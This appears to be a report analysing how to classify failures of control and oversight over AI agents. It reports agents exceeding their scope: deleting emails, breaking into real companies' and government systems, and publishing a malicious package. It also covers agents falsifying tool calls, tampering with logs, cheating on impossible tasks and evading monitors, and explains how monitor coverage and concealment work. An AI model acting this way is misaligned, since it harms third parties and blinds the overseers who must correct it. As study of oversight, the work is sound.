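| Kept | Yes | 9.33% |
| Dropped | No | 0% |
| Dropped | Yes | 55% |

The two zeros follow from the design, because an agent with no unauthorised action available cannot produce an unauthorised effect, whatever its inclinations. The informative comparison is between 9.33% and 55%. Urgency had a smaller effect, raising the rate from 49% to 61% when the limits were missing and the action was available.

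Ten further kinds of task were all urgent, with the limits dropped and the unauthorised action available. Across them, 62% of runs ended in an out-of-scope effect, with rates ranging from 30% for one model to 92% for another. When the researchers restored the limits and changed nothing else, none of the 250 runs had an out-of-scope effect. Since the unauthorised action was still available, Bouke attributes the whole drop to a change in *a*. Compaction itself did no harm when the summaries kept the limits. In four of these tasks, such summaries led to no violations, while summaries that dropped the limits had a violation rate of 87%.

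This is strong evidence that losing the limits can cause a failure of control. It does not show how often that happens in practice, because the researchers removed the limits on purpose.

### An email agent that would not stop

In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, connected an AI agent called OpenClaw to her main inbox. TechBriefly (2026) quotes her instruction to "suggest what you would archive or delete, don't action until I tell you to". The agent deleted more than 200 emails. According to Krebs on Security (2026), she ordered it by instant message to stop, but she could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer hosting it.

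The agent was able to delete emails, and its task was to tidy the inbox, but the instruction left the decision to delete to Yue. The first deletion was therefore outside the scope, and the attempt succeeded because nothing blocked it. Yue's orders to stop did not take effect in time, which was a second failure of control. The classification is the same whether the agent read her messages and continued or never processed them, though the two cases need different fixes.

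Huang presents this as a case in which human oversight was present but had no effect. Oversight worked in the narrow sense used here, because Yue saw the deletions while they were happening, but control failed.

According to Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok*, the agent had done well on a small test inbox, and Yue believes that the larger one triggered compaction. Huang states outright that the agent's memory system dropped the instruction. The Tencent experiment makes this plausible but can't confirm what happened in Yue's inbox. One of its simulated tasks was sorting a mailbox, and agents deleted messages without authorisation in 31 of 200 runs across all conditions. The AI-generated entry in the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) attributes the incident to the agent "ignoring a critical safety rule", which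 is misleading if the rule was no longer in its context.

### Agents wrongly told that they were offline

Anthropic tests the hacking skills of its Claude models with capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a fictional company's machine and find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a review of 141,006 runs found six in which Claude had broken into the systems of real organisations. The prompts described the environment as a simulation without internet access, which was false because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that built the exercises. The prompts also set no limits on where Claude could look.

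The break-ins in this case were out-of-scope effects, because the exercise was meant to target a fictional company and neither Anthropic nor Irregular could authorise break-ins at firms that had never agreed to them. The instructions did not define the scope, and the technical permissions allowed almost anything. The operator also told the agents to attack and wrongly described everything within reach as simulated, so one could argue that they followed their direction. That mistake explains much of why the break-ins happened, but it does not bring them within the scope.

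The three models involved reacted differently. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that it was part of the exercise, because it was reachable and its name matched. In a September 2026 reassessment, Anthropic replayed parts of the run with and without changes to the evidence. The model acted against the company in 69% of unchanged replays, and in 67% when Anthropic added a registration record showing a long-established business. A banner stating that access was not permitted cut the rate to 23%, mostly harmless reading, and an explicit prohibition from the operator cut it to zero. Much like the agents in the Tencent experiment, the model lacked a stated limit.

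In a more worrying case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. Early in its reasoning, it had noted that this would be a real attack if the internet were real, but it then concluded that it was in a simulation. In replays, it stopped at once 90% of the time when the latest message was a reminder that only systems named in the task were in scope, but 40% of the time when the reminder came three turns earlier. Keeping a limit in an agent's context therefore doesn't always stop the agent from exceeding it.

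The last of the three, an internal research model, lost its target when the machine shut down after 24 hours, and broke into unrelated systems while searching for a replacement. It stopped when it recognised a real company. In Bouke's model, the run had already ended in escape, so stopping later does not change the classification. Stopping was not a dependable safeguard either, because the research model stopped in only 5.5% of cases when Anthropic replayed that moment.

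### An agent that tried to give up

In August Anthropic found transcripts that its first scan had missed, including a fourth incident, from January 2026. An early checkpoint (a version saved during training) of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally gave its target the same network address as another machine, which made the exercise impossible. The model recognised this and issued a command to abort, but the command failed because Anthropic's evaluation software was misconfigured. The model tried to give up seven more times during the run. It also broke into a third party's machine, gained administrator access with a password it found there, and read one person's personal information.

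Nobody ordered this agent to stop, so it did not disobey anyone. Bouke records a tendency to stop but a safe-stop hazard of zero, since none of the agent's attempts to stop took effect. The incident is a failure of control because of the break-in. If the agent had just kept trying permitted routes until its budget ran out, the incident would have been only a fault in the evaluation software.

The broken command was still a cause, because it left the agent no approved way out of an impossible task. When Anthropic replayed the research model's run with a working command for ending the task and a promise of no penalty, the model gave up every time within four turns of finding its target gone. Bouke also cites ImpossibleBench, a test by Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, in which letting GPT-5 flag an impossible task for a human reduced its cheating rate from 54% to 9%.

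### Whether intent should matter

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue of cases in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, scores overreach by how far an agent "knowingly" went beyond its intended scope. Bouke counts any action aimed outside the scope as overreach, "regardless of intent", and Eurasia Review's article likewise doesn't require proof that the machine meant to defy anyone.

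Whether an agent knew its limits matters because it helps predict what will prevent the next incident. In the main part of the Tencent experiment, agents went beyond their scope in 165 runs after losing the limits from their context and in 28 runs with the limits still there. Restoring the limits might prevent most of the 165 but cannot help with the 28. METR's criterion also keeps honest mistakes out of a catalogue meant to track misconduct.

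It is very hard to establish what an agent knew. In July Anthropic wrote that Claude believed the systems it attacked were simulated. In September it withdrew that claim, saying it had relied too heavily on the model's own statements. During the PyPI run, Mythos 5 clearly identified the evidence as real in about 1% of its actions, while fresh copies of the model, shown the same outputs one at a time, judged 79% of them real. The model also admitted possible harm about twice as often when told that its answer was private. When Anthropic examined the model's internal activity, it found only weak hints. A regulator with a short incident report has little chance of establishing what a model knew if its developer cannot.

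An agent's own account afterwards is not enough to tell whether it went beyond its direction. International Business Times UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* reports that Yue's agent apologised for deleting emails and promised not to do it again. A model can write such an apology from the complaint alone, whether or not it still had the instruction when it deleted the emails.

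An agent can go beyond its direction even if it means well. In one test in Bouke's audit, Claude 4 contacted regulators and the media on its own initiative. Bouke classes this as out of scope because the operator had not sanctioned it.

Bouke's rule is better for deciding whether control failed, because control depends on whether the operator's direction held. What the agent knew should be recorded in a separate field. There, instead of judging what the agent believed, an assessor can use logs to check whether the limit was in the agent's context when it acted and how recently it had appeared. The limit was probably no longer in context when Yue's agent acted. In Anthropic's evaluations, it was never in context because nobody had written it into the prompt.

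## How to tell whether an agent's actions could be observed

An assessor needs a record of the run to check what was in an agent's context. Judging oversight also starts with that record, but having one does not mean anybody observed the agent. For each action, the assessor has to ask whether anything recorded it, whether the record is complete and accurate, whether a person can understand it, whether anyone responsible looked at it, and whether they looked in time to act. A "no" to any of these questions is a failure of oversight, and each failure needs a different fix. The manager's invoice agent could fail in all five ways.

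| Question | How the answer could be "no" | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Did anything record the action? | The agent pays through a website that the log does not cover. | Extend the log to the website. |
| Is the record complete and accurate? | The agent writes the log itself and can edit it. | Store the log where the agent cannot change it, and compare it with the bank statement. |
| Can a person understand it? | The entry for a payment is "ran script". | Log the amount, the payee and the invoice number. |
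| Did anyone look? | Notices go to a mailbox that nobody opens. | Give a named person the job, or a program that alerts her. |
| Did they look in time to act? | The manager reads notices on Fridays, but the bank can recall a payment only on the same day. | Send an immediate alert, or hold large payments until she has looked. |

Fixing one problem often exposes another. For example, if the manager extends the log to the payment website but still never opens the mailbox, she knows no more than before.

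### Unobservable and unwatched actions

An agent's action could not have been observed if nothing recorded it, or if the record was false or unintelligible. If an accurate, intelligible record existed but nobody consulted it in time, the action could have been observed but wasn't. Control theory's observability test concerns only the first problem, since a system can pass it even if nobody reads the instruments.

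The difference between an unwatched action and an unrecorded one matters most after the event. People can still discover an unwatched action, as Anthropic did when it searched its stored evaluation runs, but an unrecorded one may never be found. The difference also affects who is responsible. A clerk who ignored a clear log neglected her job, but if the log omitted the payment, she could not have done her job, and blaming her would make her the "liability sponge" that Fink warned of.

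Whether an action could be observed is harder to judge at a large developer. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI found one incident by reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". According to The Indian Express, the company's review of its recent incidents involves 50 petabytes of data and costs more than $500,000 a day. No staff could read all of that, so it would be unreasonable to call every stored action observable. It is fairer to call an action observable if an automated search that the operator could afford would have found it. A search can still miss an incident, as Anthropic's first scan did with one that the company found only in August.

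### What a usable record contains

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, set out what investigators need in order to find the causes of an incident. They group it under three headings:

- **Activity logs** hold everything that enters or leaves the model and the software around it. This includes the instructions, the web pages the agent read, its written reasoning and its actions, all with timestamps and identifiers.
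- **System documentation** identifies the exact version of the model and its settings, and lists recent changes to its training and software. For serious incidents, investigators may also need access to the system itself so that they can rerun what happened.
- **Tool information** covers what each tool allowed the agent to do, what the agent tried to do with it, how it got access, and which errors occurred. It also includes the state of the tool before and after, such as the contents of a shopping cart.

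Information about an agent's tools can fill gaps in its activity log. For example, a browser agent's log may consist of screenshots, which don't show that the user accepted a data-collection policy in an earlier session.

Much of this material is private or commercially sensitive, so a developer can observe actions that are largely unobservable to everyone else. Ezell and colleagues therefore recommend that incident reports contain redacted logs and that developers keep the complete logs for investigators who ask. As an example of what happens without such logs, they cite EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let a malicious email make the assistant reveal confidential data. Microsoft fixed the flaw after researchers reported it. The public advisories describe what happened, but outsiders cannot tell from them why the assistant complied or how well the fix works.

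How long a company keeps its logs also limits which actions it can observe. When the paper appeared, Anthropic by default stored inputs and outputs for 30 days, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies. Some approved customers of OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements under which the companies stored nothing by default. If a company deletes its logs after 30 days but takes 50 days to notice a problem, it can no longer observe an action that was observable when it happened. The paper suggests keeping logs longer where incidents are more likely or could be more severe, such as when an agent can make purchases from a user's account.

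The list comes from a framework of possible causes, and EchoLeak illustrates it but doesn't test whether the listed material is sufficient. The list covers the agent and its tools. To establish whether anyone looked, an investigator also needs records about the people, including which alerts went out, who opened them and when. Without these records, the investigator can't tell an ignored alert from one that never arrived.

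### Whether the record can be trusted and understood

Agents sometimes falsify their own logs. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research spent six days at the company examining what the agents had done. MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026) reports that about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated contained successfully falsified tool calls, though on a small scale. According to The Indian Express, roughly one in five of the agents involved tried to tamper with their activity records.

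These two figures can't be combined into a success rate, because one counts transcripts and the other counts agents. The 7% is also a minimum, because it excludes any falsification that deceived the researchers. Even so, the finding means that the absence of suspicious entries in a log is weak evidence if the agent could have altered the log. In that case, the assessor needs a second record from a source the agent could not reach, such as the bank's own statement.

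An accurate record can still be hard to interpret. The agent's written reasoning, or chain of thought, is the easiest part to read, and in some tests models wrote down a plan to cheat before carrying it out. But Ezell and colleagues caution that this reasoning does not always match the process that produced the action. They also cite Baker and colleagues, who found that penalising a model for reasoning about cheating can lead it to hide the behaviour. Training an agent to produce more acceptable reasoning may therefore make the record less reliable.

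To understand an action, an observer also needs to know what the agent was allowed to do. Chetan Arora of Monash University told The Indian Express that a monitoring system "can only be as good as the boundary it checks against". A manager who never set a payment limit could read every entry in a perfect log and still not know which payments should worry her.

### Coverage, flag rate and detection delay

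Three measures describe how well monitoring works. Coverage is the share of an agent's activity that a monitor examines. The flag rate is the share of examined bad actions that the monitor marks as suspicious. The detection delay is the time between a bad action and its detection.

METR has described a basic monitor in which one AI system examines each action that another proposes. If the action looks harmful, the monitor pauses the run and a person reviews it. METR found that this could fail in several ways, according to The Indian Express. An action may never reach the monitor, which is a gap in coverage. It may also fall outside the monitor's criteria or evade detection, both of which lower the flag rate. The human reviewer may also wrongly clear a flagged action.

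These losses multiply. Suppose a monitor covers 90% of the invoice agent's actions, flags 80% of the bad ones it examines, and passes them to a reviewer who recognises 90% of those. The share of bad actions that the office catches is then:

0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.648

That is about 65%, but only if bad actions are as common in the covered part as elsewhere. If half of them occur in the uncovered tenth, the office catches 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9, or 36%. High coverage is therefore less reassuring when the uncovered part is where the agent has the most freedom.

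A high flag rate can also be misleading, because a monitor can catch most bad actions by flagging almost everything. Even a monitor that flags only 1% of harmless actions can raise mostly false alarms. If 10 of 100,000 actions are bad and the monitor flags 80% of them, it raises 8 correct alarms and about 1,000 false ones. The reviewer then has to read more than a hundred alarms for each bad action the monitor catches.

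The flag rate is the hardest of the three to measure, because nobody knows how many bad actions the monitor missed. Testers can plant bad actions and count how many the monitor flags, but the result applies only to actions like those. Arora says current monitors are likely to miss slow attempts that never look dramatic, changes to an agent's own logs, the use of a permitted tool for an unintended purpose, and coordination among agents. In the Hugging Face case, he says, none of the roughly 700 agents looked suspicious individually. A monitor that examined every action of every agent separately would have had complete coverage but could still have missed what they were doing together.

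A detection delay, like the response time to a stop order, is useful only when compared with the time left to act. Average delays are also too low, because they include only the actions that were eventually found. If the manager discovers six bad payments after a day each and never discovers four others, her average delay is one day. If an audit finds those four after 300 days, the average rises to about 121 days, even though her monitoring is no worse.

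### The Australian statistics portal

In June 2026 OpenAI asked an experimental internal model to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in the Australian state of Victoria. The model was supposed to use published statistics, but it got into non-public parts of the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a portal run by Services Australia, where it retrieved internal files and wrote files to the server. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the model "took actions that we had not authorised it to take". This was a failure of control, and the dates show the extent to which oversight failed as well.

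The dates below are in Australian eastern time. All but the last come from Information Age, which drew on documents tabled in parliament. The last comes from Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

| Event | Date in 2026 | Days since the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| The agent breaks into the portal | 19 June | 0 |
| OpenAI's security team has documented the incident | 12 August | 54 |
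| OpenAI emails Services Australia | 10 September | 83 |
| Services Australia first sees the email | 11 September | 84 |
| Services Australia confirms the vulnerability | 15 September | 88 |
| The Australian government discloses the incident | 24 September | 97 |

Bouke dates the event to 18 June and its detection to 11 August, which matches the same timeline in American time. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* counts one day more than the table because it starts from the American date and ends on the Australian one. In its statement, OpenAI dates the discovery only to "mid-August". The tabled documents show that the security team had recorded the incident by 12 August. Somebody may have noticed it slightly earlier, so 54 days is best read as an upper estimate of the detection delay.

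OpenAI had a record of the run, because its staff found the incident in stored data. It is less clear how complete that record was or how well staff first read it. According to the 10 September email to Services Australia, OpenAI had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, but the later statement lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. The record was mostly understandable, since OpenAI could reconstruct the agent's task and most of its steps. In a related case at Victoria's health department, agents used an exposed access key to retrieve survey statistics. OpenAI says it is unclear how far that information should have been accessible, because this depends on the policies of the agency that holds it, so a log of the agent's actions could not settle the question.

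The clearest failure was that nobody was watching the activity, though it could have been observed. OpenAI began reviewing its earlier runs only after the Hugging Face incident in July, and by then the files had been out of the portal for weeks. The company says its current monitoring would have detected the activity and paged a team for urgent review, which supports the view that it was observable. This claim is plausible, but it was made with hindsight about one known case, so it is little evidence of how often the monitoring would flag cases that nobody has found yet.

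Before the agent turned to the Medicare portal, it tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Arora argues that a monitor should flag an agent that is denied access and then tries another way. A prompt alert on the failed attempt might have given OpenAI time to stop the run before the break-in.

The portal's owner did not detect the intrusion either. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would examine why government systems had failed to detect it, according to Cyprus Mail. Services Australia learned of it from an email to an inbox that staff checked once a day. An incident record should give each organisation its own detection date, because the delays of 54 days at OpenAI and 84 days at Services Australia had different causes.

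The 29 days between OpenAI's documentation of the incident and its email were a failure to notify, not a failure of oversight in the narrow sense, since the operator already knew. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), published on 28 September, apologises for the company's response as well as for the access itself. Part of the delay in publishing may have been deliberate. Tom's Hardware says OpenAI's reporting framework has a "Slow Track" for incidents that affect third parties, which allows time for security work before full disclosure. That could justify delaying publication, but hardly a delay in telling the agency whose server was vulnerable.

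OpenAI's fixes address both failures. It blocked live internet access in the research environments involved and now supplies stored copies of web pages, which limits what an agent can reach even if nobody is watching. It also expanded its monitoring, which should shorten the delay in detection but not prevent the first unauthorised step. The News International's *OpenAI admits ‘not good enough’ response to Australia government hacks* reports that the new measures allowed the company to alert the government of New South Wales to another hack within 48 hours. This is a large improvement in detection if the 48 hours ran from the hack itself, but if they ran from its discovery, only notification is known to have improved.

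### When nobody knows the detection date

The portal case has dates, but Bouke found no detection date for most of the incidents in his audit that occurred during evaluations. He recommends that every incident report give the dates of the event, its detection and its disclosure.

An assessor who does not know when an agent's actions were detected may be unable to tell which failure occurred. OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki and used it as a message board. Fortune (2026) reports that the company did not say when it had learned of this, while unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks. If employees knew while the agents were still active, the agents were observed and the failure was in how the company responded. If they learned only afterwards, oversight failed as well.

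The same uncertainty applies to the Hugging Face incident. US Senator Josh Hawley alleges that OpenAI knew its agents were misbehaving and let the evaluations continue. According to MeriTalk, the outside researchers did not determine when the company became aware. They mainly examined activity from 7 to 13 July, although agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May. If Hawley is right, oversight in the narrow sense worked, but OpenAI failed to act on what it saw.

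### How concealment distorts incident counts

Bouke separates monitors that can stop a run from monitors that only record it, and warns against merging the two in an analysis. Concealing an action from the first kind can let a run continue when it would have been stopped, while concealing it from the second kind can leave people knowing less about what happened.

Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of completing its task and a 1% chance of escaping its scope at each attempt. With unlimited attempts, 500 of 1,000 runs end in an escape. A monitor with a 2% chance of stopping the run at each attempt reduces that to 250, because escapes are then one in four endings. If the agent hides its conduct well enough to halve the monitor's chance, this concealment raises the number of escapes to about 333.

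With a monitor that only records, there are 500 escapes regardless of how many the agents conceal. If they conceal 40% of them, the operator counts 300. A second operator, whose monitor can stop runs, has 333 escapes and counts all of them if it eventually finds every one. Anyone comparing the two counts would then conclude that the first operator was safer, even though it had more escapes.

The example assumes that agents behave the same whether or not anything is recording them, and it covers only single runs. Over several runs, a recording monitor can prevent harm if people read the record and change the next run.

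The data omit the attempts and effects that agents hid successfully, so the recorded cases will make agents look more open about their conduct than they are. Multiplying the number of recorded cases by a fixed factor would not correct for this, because the share that agents hide probably differs between models and between tasks.

Incident counts also rise when people search harder. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about possible unauthorised activity by its agents. Many of those notices may concern events that were months old when the company began to look. Anthropic told the Australian inquiry that it had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar breaches of Australian government websites. That result is stronger evidence than silence from a company that has not searched, but how much stronger depends on the flag rate of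 the search. An increase in reported incidents during 2026 may therefore reflect worse behaviour, better detection or both, and it is impossible to tell which from the totals alone.

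## How industrial plants, power grids and aviation classify lost control and lost view

Factory operators, power grid operators and airlines had to classify lost control and lost view long before AI agents existed. Their rules differ mainly in how they treat events that involve both.

### MITRE's categories for industrial plants

Computers run much of the machinery in a waterworks or an aluminium plant. Operators usually watch the process and send it commands through the same screens, so an attacker who reaches those screens can interfere with either. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains a public catalogue of such attacks, ATT&CK for ICS (industrial control systems). It sorts their effects into twelve categories, six of which cover three kinds of interference, each applied to control and to view.

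| | Denial | Loss | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Control** | For a time, operators cannot adjust the process. | Operators cannot issue any commands, even after the interference has stopped. | The attacker changes settings or sends commands to the machinery. |
| **View** | For a time, operators receive no status reports. The display recovers once the interference stops. | Operators receive no reports until someone restarts the equipment or works it by hand. | The display shows something other than the real state of the process. |

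The other six categories cover further kinds of harm, such as damaged property, stolen information and lost revenue.

Alexander, Belisle and Steele (2020) explain in *MITRE ATT&CK for Industrial Control Systems* that the names "denial" and "loss" reflect how long recovery takes. Denial is temporary and loss lasts longer, but they give no number of hours that separates the two. Manipulation, the third column of the grid, can be brief or sustained. The term describes what the attacker did to the commands or readings rather than how long recovery takes.

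Operators can lose control of a system while everybody can still see or hear what is happening. MITRE's *Denial of Control* (2020) gives the example of Dallas in 2017, when emergency officials could not switch off false siren alarms from their headquarters. Operators can also lose only their view of a system, which according to MITRE's *Loss of View* (2020) can happen without any effect on the physical process. Pumps, for example, can keep running correctly while nobody in the control room can confirm it, as with the invoice agent and the unread mailbox.

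False readings can do more damage than missing ones. MITRE's *Manipulation of View* (2020) warns that deceived operators may send commands that cause faults or even catastrophic failures, although the controls themselves are working correctly. The best-known example is Stuxnet, malicious software that replayed process readings to operators to hide its interference. MITRE's *Manipulation of Control* (2020) also lists Stuxnet, because it could override legitimate commands and send damaging ones.

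MITRE recommends the same repairs for lost control and lost view, which complicates the idea that they need different ones. MITRE's *Loss of Control* (2020) recommends backups, a separate communication channel and duplicate equipment, as do its entries for loss of view, denial of control and denial of view. For manipulation of control and manipulation of view, MITRE replaces duplicate equipment with ways to prove that messages are genuine. The remedy therefore depends on whether the attacker blocked or falsified messages, and hardly at all on whether the messages carried commands or readings. This makes sense in a plant where both travel over the same network. It applies less well to the invoice agent, whose payment limit and notices depend on separate systems.

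MITRE illustrates its categories with known attacks, hacker groups and malicious programs. Six entries appear under loss of control and nine under loss of view. Five appear under both, so there are ten different entries:

| Listed under | Entries |
|---|---|
| Both losses | 5 |
| Loss of control only | 1 |
| Loss of view only | 4 |

One of the five is a series of attacks on American water utilities in 2026. The attackers changed the passwords on internet-connected controllers, so the utilities could neither command nor monitor equipment such as water towers. In one of the cases where only view was lost, attackers installed an older version of a device's software that had no monitoring function.

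The only entry listed under loss of control but not loss of view is the 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid, and it may belong under both. MITRE records elsewhere that the attackers used KillDisk, a program that erases disks, and it lists KillDisk under loss of view. If the attack did cause both, every recorded loss of control came with a loss of view. The ten entries are examples rather than a random sample, and they mix attacks with the tools used in them, so they can't be used to estimate how often loss of control comes with loss of view. But they fit the expectation that the two failures tend to occur together.

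MITRE's *Denial of View* (2020) includes a simpler case in which both view and control were lost. During an attack on the sewage system of Maroochy, Australia, the attacker temporarily shut an investigator out of the network. The investigator could neither see the state of the system nor send it commands, and MITRE lists the attack under both denial of view and denial of control.

### The Norsk Hydro attack

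In March 2019, LockerGoga ransomware spread through the computers of Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminium producer. Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022) reconstructs the attack from public sources. An employee had probably opened an infected email attachment two to three weeks earlier. At about 22:45 UTC on 18 March, an operator at the company's Magnor plant found a ransom note on a computer. About four hours later, a senior manager ordered the shutdown of 23,000 PCs and 3,000 servers, and employees unplugged power and network cables. Plants then ran by hand for three to four weeks, and the company lost more than $71 million.

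MITRE lists the LockerGoga attack under both loss of control and loss of view. Its entry, *LockerGoga (S0372)*, describes the two losses in the same words, apart from "control" and "view", and reports that each forced the company to switch to manual operations. Idaho National Laboratory also assigns both labels. However, Jeffries, Saravia and colleagues (2022) assign neither in *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study*, although they work at MITRE and use its categories.

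| Label | MITRE's catalogue | Idaho National Laboratory | Jeffries and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Yes | Yes | No |
| Loss of view | Yes | Yes | No |
| Loss of availability | No | Yes | Yes |
| Loss of productivity and revenue | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The only impact that all three codings include is the company's loss of productivity and revenue. Part of the disagreement is factual. Jeffries and colleagues say the ransomware did not directly affect control systems, but Idaho National Laboratory reports that the attackers deleted or encrypted operators' control screens. The rest depends on whether "control" includes manual control. Staff had lost control through the computers, but they could still work many of the machines by hand, with paper manuals and the help of retired colleagues.

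Idaho National Laboratory traces both the loss of control and the loss of view to the company's decision to shut down its network. The attackers forced that decision, but the shutdown was also a successful act of control because it stopped the ransomware from spreading. The same coding could be misleading for AI agents. Suppose an operator stops a misbehaving agent by disconnecting its server, which also cuts off the log. A coder following the laboratory's approach would record a loss of control and a loss of view in addition to the agent's original misconduct, even though both losses resulted from a stop order that worked. To prevent this, a record needs to show who caused each loss as well as which losses occurred.

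Multiple labels therefore let a coder record both failures but don't ensure that two coders will choose the same labels. A missing label is also hard to interpret. Jeffries and colleagues may have considered loss of view and rejected it, or may have selected only the most important outcomes. They recommend that plants train for simulated losses of control and view, so they evidently thought both were relevant.

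The attack also illustrates that many warning signs can be observable and still go unwatched. Idaho National Laboratory identified 123 signs that could have accompanied the attack before the shutdown, such as unusual logins and unfamiliar programs. It judged 105 of them highly perceivable, yet the first thing anyone acted on was a ransom note. But the analysts inferred many of these signs from LockerGoga's general behavior, so the count does not show what Norsk Hydro's own logs contained.

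### The North American grid's joint trigger

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes mandatory standards for the companies that run North America's high-voltage grid. Its standard *Event Reporting* (EOP-004-4) requires them to report to NERC a "complete loss of monitoring or control capability" that lasts at least 30 continuous minutes at a staffed control centre. They must report within 24 hours of recognising that the event meets this threshold, or by the end of the next business day if that is later.

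The word "or" means that either loss triggers a report, so the company doesn't have to decide which one occurred before it reports. The word "complete" narrows the trigger considerably.

| What the control centre loses | Does it meet the trigger? |
|---|---|
| All monitoring for 40 minutes, while commands still work | Yes |
| All ability to send commands for 40 minutes, while displays still work | Yes |
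| Both for 40 minutes | Yes |
| Most of its monitoring for a whole day | No, because the loss is not complete |
| All monitoring for 20 minutes, then all control for the next 20 | Unclear |

In the last case, the centre lacks one capability or the other for 40 continuous minutes, but never lacks the same one for as long as 30. The wording can be read either way.

An earlier reporting form, NERC's *EOP-004*, had a narrower trigger, with a box for a complete loss of monitoring capability and no mention of control. NERC says the present wording clarifies the trigger and better fits its process for analysing events. The current form has one box for loss of monitoring and loss of control, and the written description is optional. If a company ticks the box and writes nothing, NERC's analysts have to ask which capability failed.

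Companies can instead send NERC the *Electric Emergency Incident and Disturbance Report* that they file with the U.S. Department of Energy. In a version of the form valid until May 2027, criterion 26 has the same joint trigger. This form preserves more of the distinction between lost control and lost view, because filers tick every criterion that applies and then describe the impact in a separate list. One box in that list is for the loss, failure or evacuation of a control centre, and another is for lost or degraded monitoring or communication systems. There is no box for a centre where operators can monitor the grid but cannot control it.

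A final report, due within 72 hours, must include a narrative of the event and its cause. The U.S. Department of Energy treats most of the tick-box page as public information but can withhold the narrative if an exemption applies. An outside researcher may therefore know that a control centre met criterion 26 but be unable to find out what its operators could still see or do.

The joint trigger looks likely to stay in the next version of the standard, EOP-004-5, which NERC's board adopted in June 2026. *Summary of Proposed Reliability Standard* (2026), from Ontario's grid operator, IESO, describes new rules for sudden losses of solar, wind and battery power and mentions no change to this trigger. The US energy regulator has since approved the new version, according to the American Public Power Association. A draft of NERC's *Implementation Plan* (2024) allowed about two years after approval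 before the new version took effect. If the final plan kept that period, the present version will apply until late 2028.

### The blackout of August 2003

On 14 August 2003 about 50 million people in the north-eastern United States and Ontario lost power. The trouble began in northern Ohio, in the area of a utility called FirstEnergy, where the software that warned operators of faults had stopped working. The joint US–Canadian task force that investigated the blackout published a detailed chronology in its final report of 2004. The main steps, in local time, were these:

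| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 14:14 | FirstEnergy's alarm software fails without any warning to the operators. |
| 14:32 | A neighbouring utility telephones about a line that briefly disconnected. FirstEnergy's operators have seen no alarm. |
| 15:05 | A major transmission line sags into a tree and disconnects. |
| 15:32 | A second line does the same. |
| 15:41 | A third line does the same. |
| About 15:42 | FirstEnergy's operators recognise that their alarm system is not working. |
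| 16:06 | The Sammis–Star line disconnects under overload, and failures begin to spread too fast for anyone to stop. |
| 16:13 | The spread of failures is largely over. |

FirstEnergy's operators did not know for almost 90 minutes that they had lost their alarms. Alexander and colleagues distinguish failures that become apparent promptly from those that stay hidden, and give safety systems as an example of the second kind because these stay dormant until something goes wrong. An alarm failure can also stay hidden, because a working alarm is silent too when nothing is wrong. When the neighbouring utility called, the operators took their alarms' silence as a sign that nothing had happened.

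Until 16:06 the operators still had some control over the outcome. The task force concluded that cutting off about 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before the Sammis–Star line failed might have prevented the wider blackout. But this would have deliberately left many customers without power, which operators are unlikely to do on a day that looks normal. The loss of view came first and lasted for most of the time in which control was still possible. When the operators understood their situation, they had about 24 minutes left.

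The alarm failure was one of several causes. FirstEnergy had let trees grow too close to its lines, and the lines would have touched them even if someone had been watching. The regional coordinator, which should also have been monitoring the grid, had problems with its own analysis software for much of the afternoon. A working alarm would have given the operators more time, but they might still not have used it well.

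The alarm failure alone might not meet today's reporting trigger. Grid data still reached the operators' screens, although more slowly than usual, so a lawyer could argue that monitoring was never completely lost. The reporting deadline also runs from when the company recognises the event, so a company that doesn't know its monitoring has failed has no deadline to meet. Any rule for reporting lost view has this weakness.

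### Loss of control and controlled flight into terrain

On 28 November 1979 an Air New Zealand sightseeing flight struck Mount Erebus in Antarctica, killing all 257 people on board. The aircraft had no fault and followed the route in its navigation computer. The airline had corrected the route's coordinates shortly before the flight without telling the crew, who believed they were flying over flat sea ice. The white slope ahead blended into the cloud. The ground-proximity warning sounded about six seconds before impact, and the captain called for full power, but it was too late to climb away.

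In aviation, controlled flight into terrain (CFIT) is an in-flight collision or near collision with terrain, water or an obstacle, without any indication that the crew had lost control. This definition comes from a taxonomy that the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST), an American partnership of government and industry, developed with the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency. The same taxonomy's category for loss of control in flight, LOC-I, covers aircraft that go out of control or deviate from their intended flight path in the air.

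The two categories resemble failures of oversight and failures of control, but the match isn't exact. The definition of CFIT requires a collision and intact control but doesn't refer to what the crew knew, although their ignorance of the terrain is the usual explanation. The usage notes exclude some other explanations, such as suicide, which belongs under security-related events. Investigators can therefore assign the category from the wreckage and the flight recorders without reconstructing anyone's beliefs, so they avoid the difficulty developers face in establishing what a model knew.

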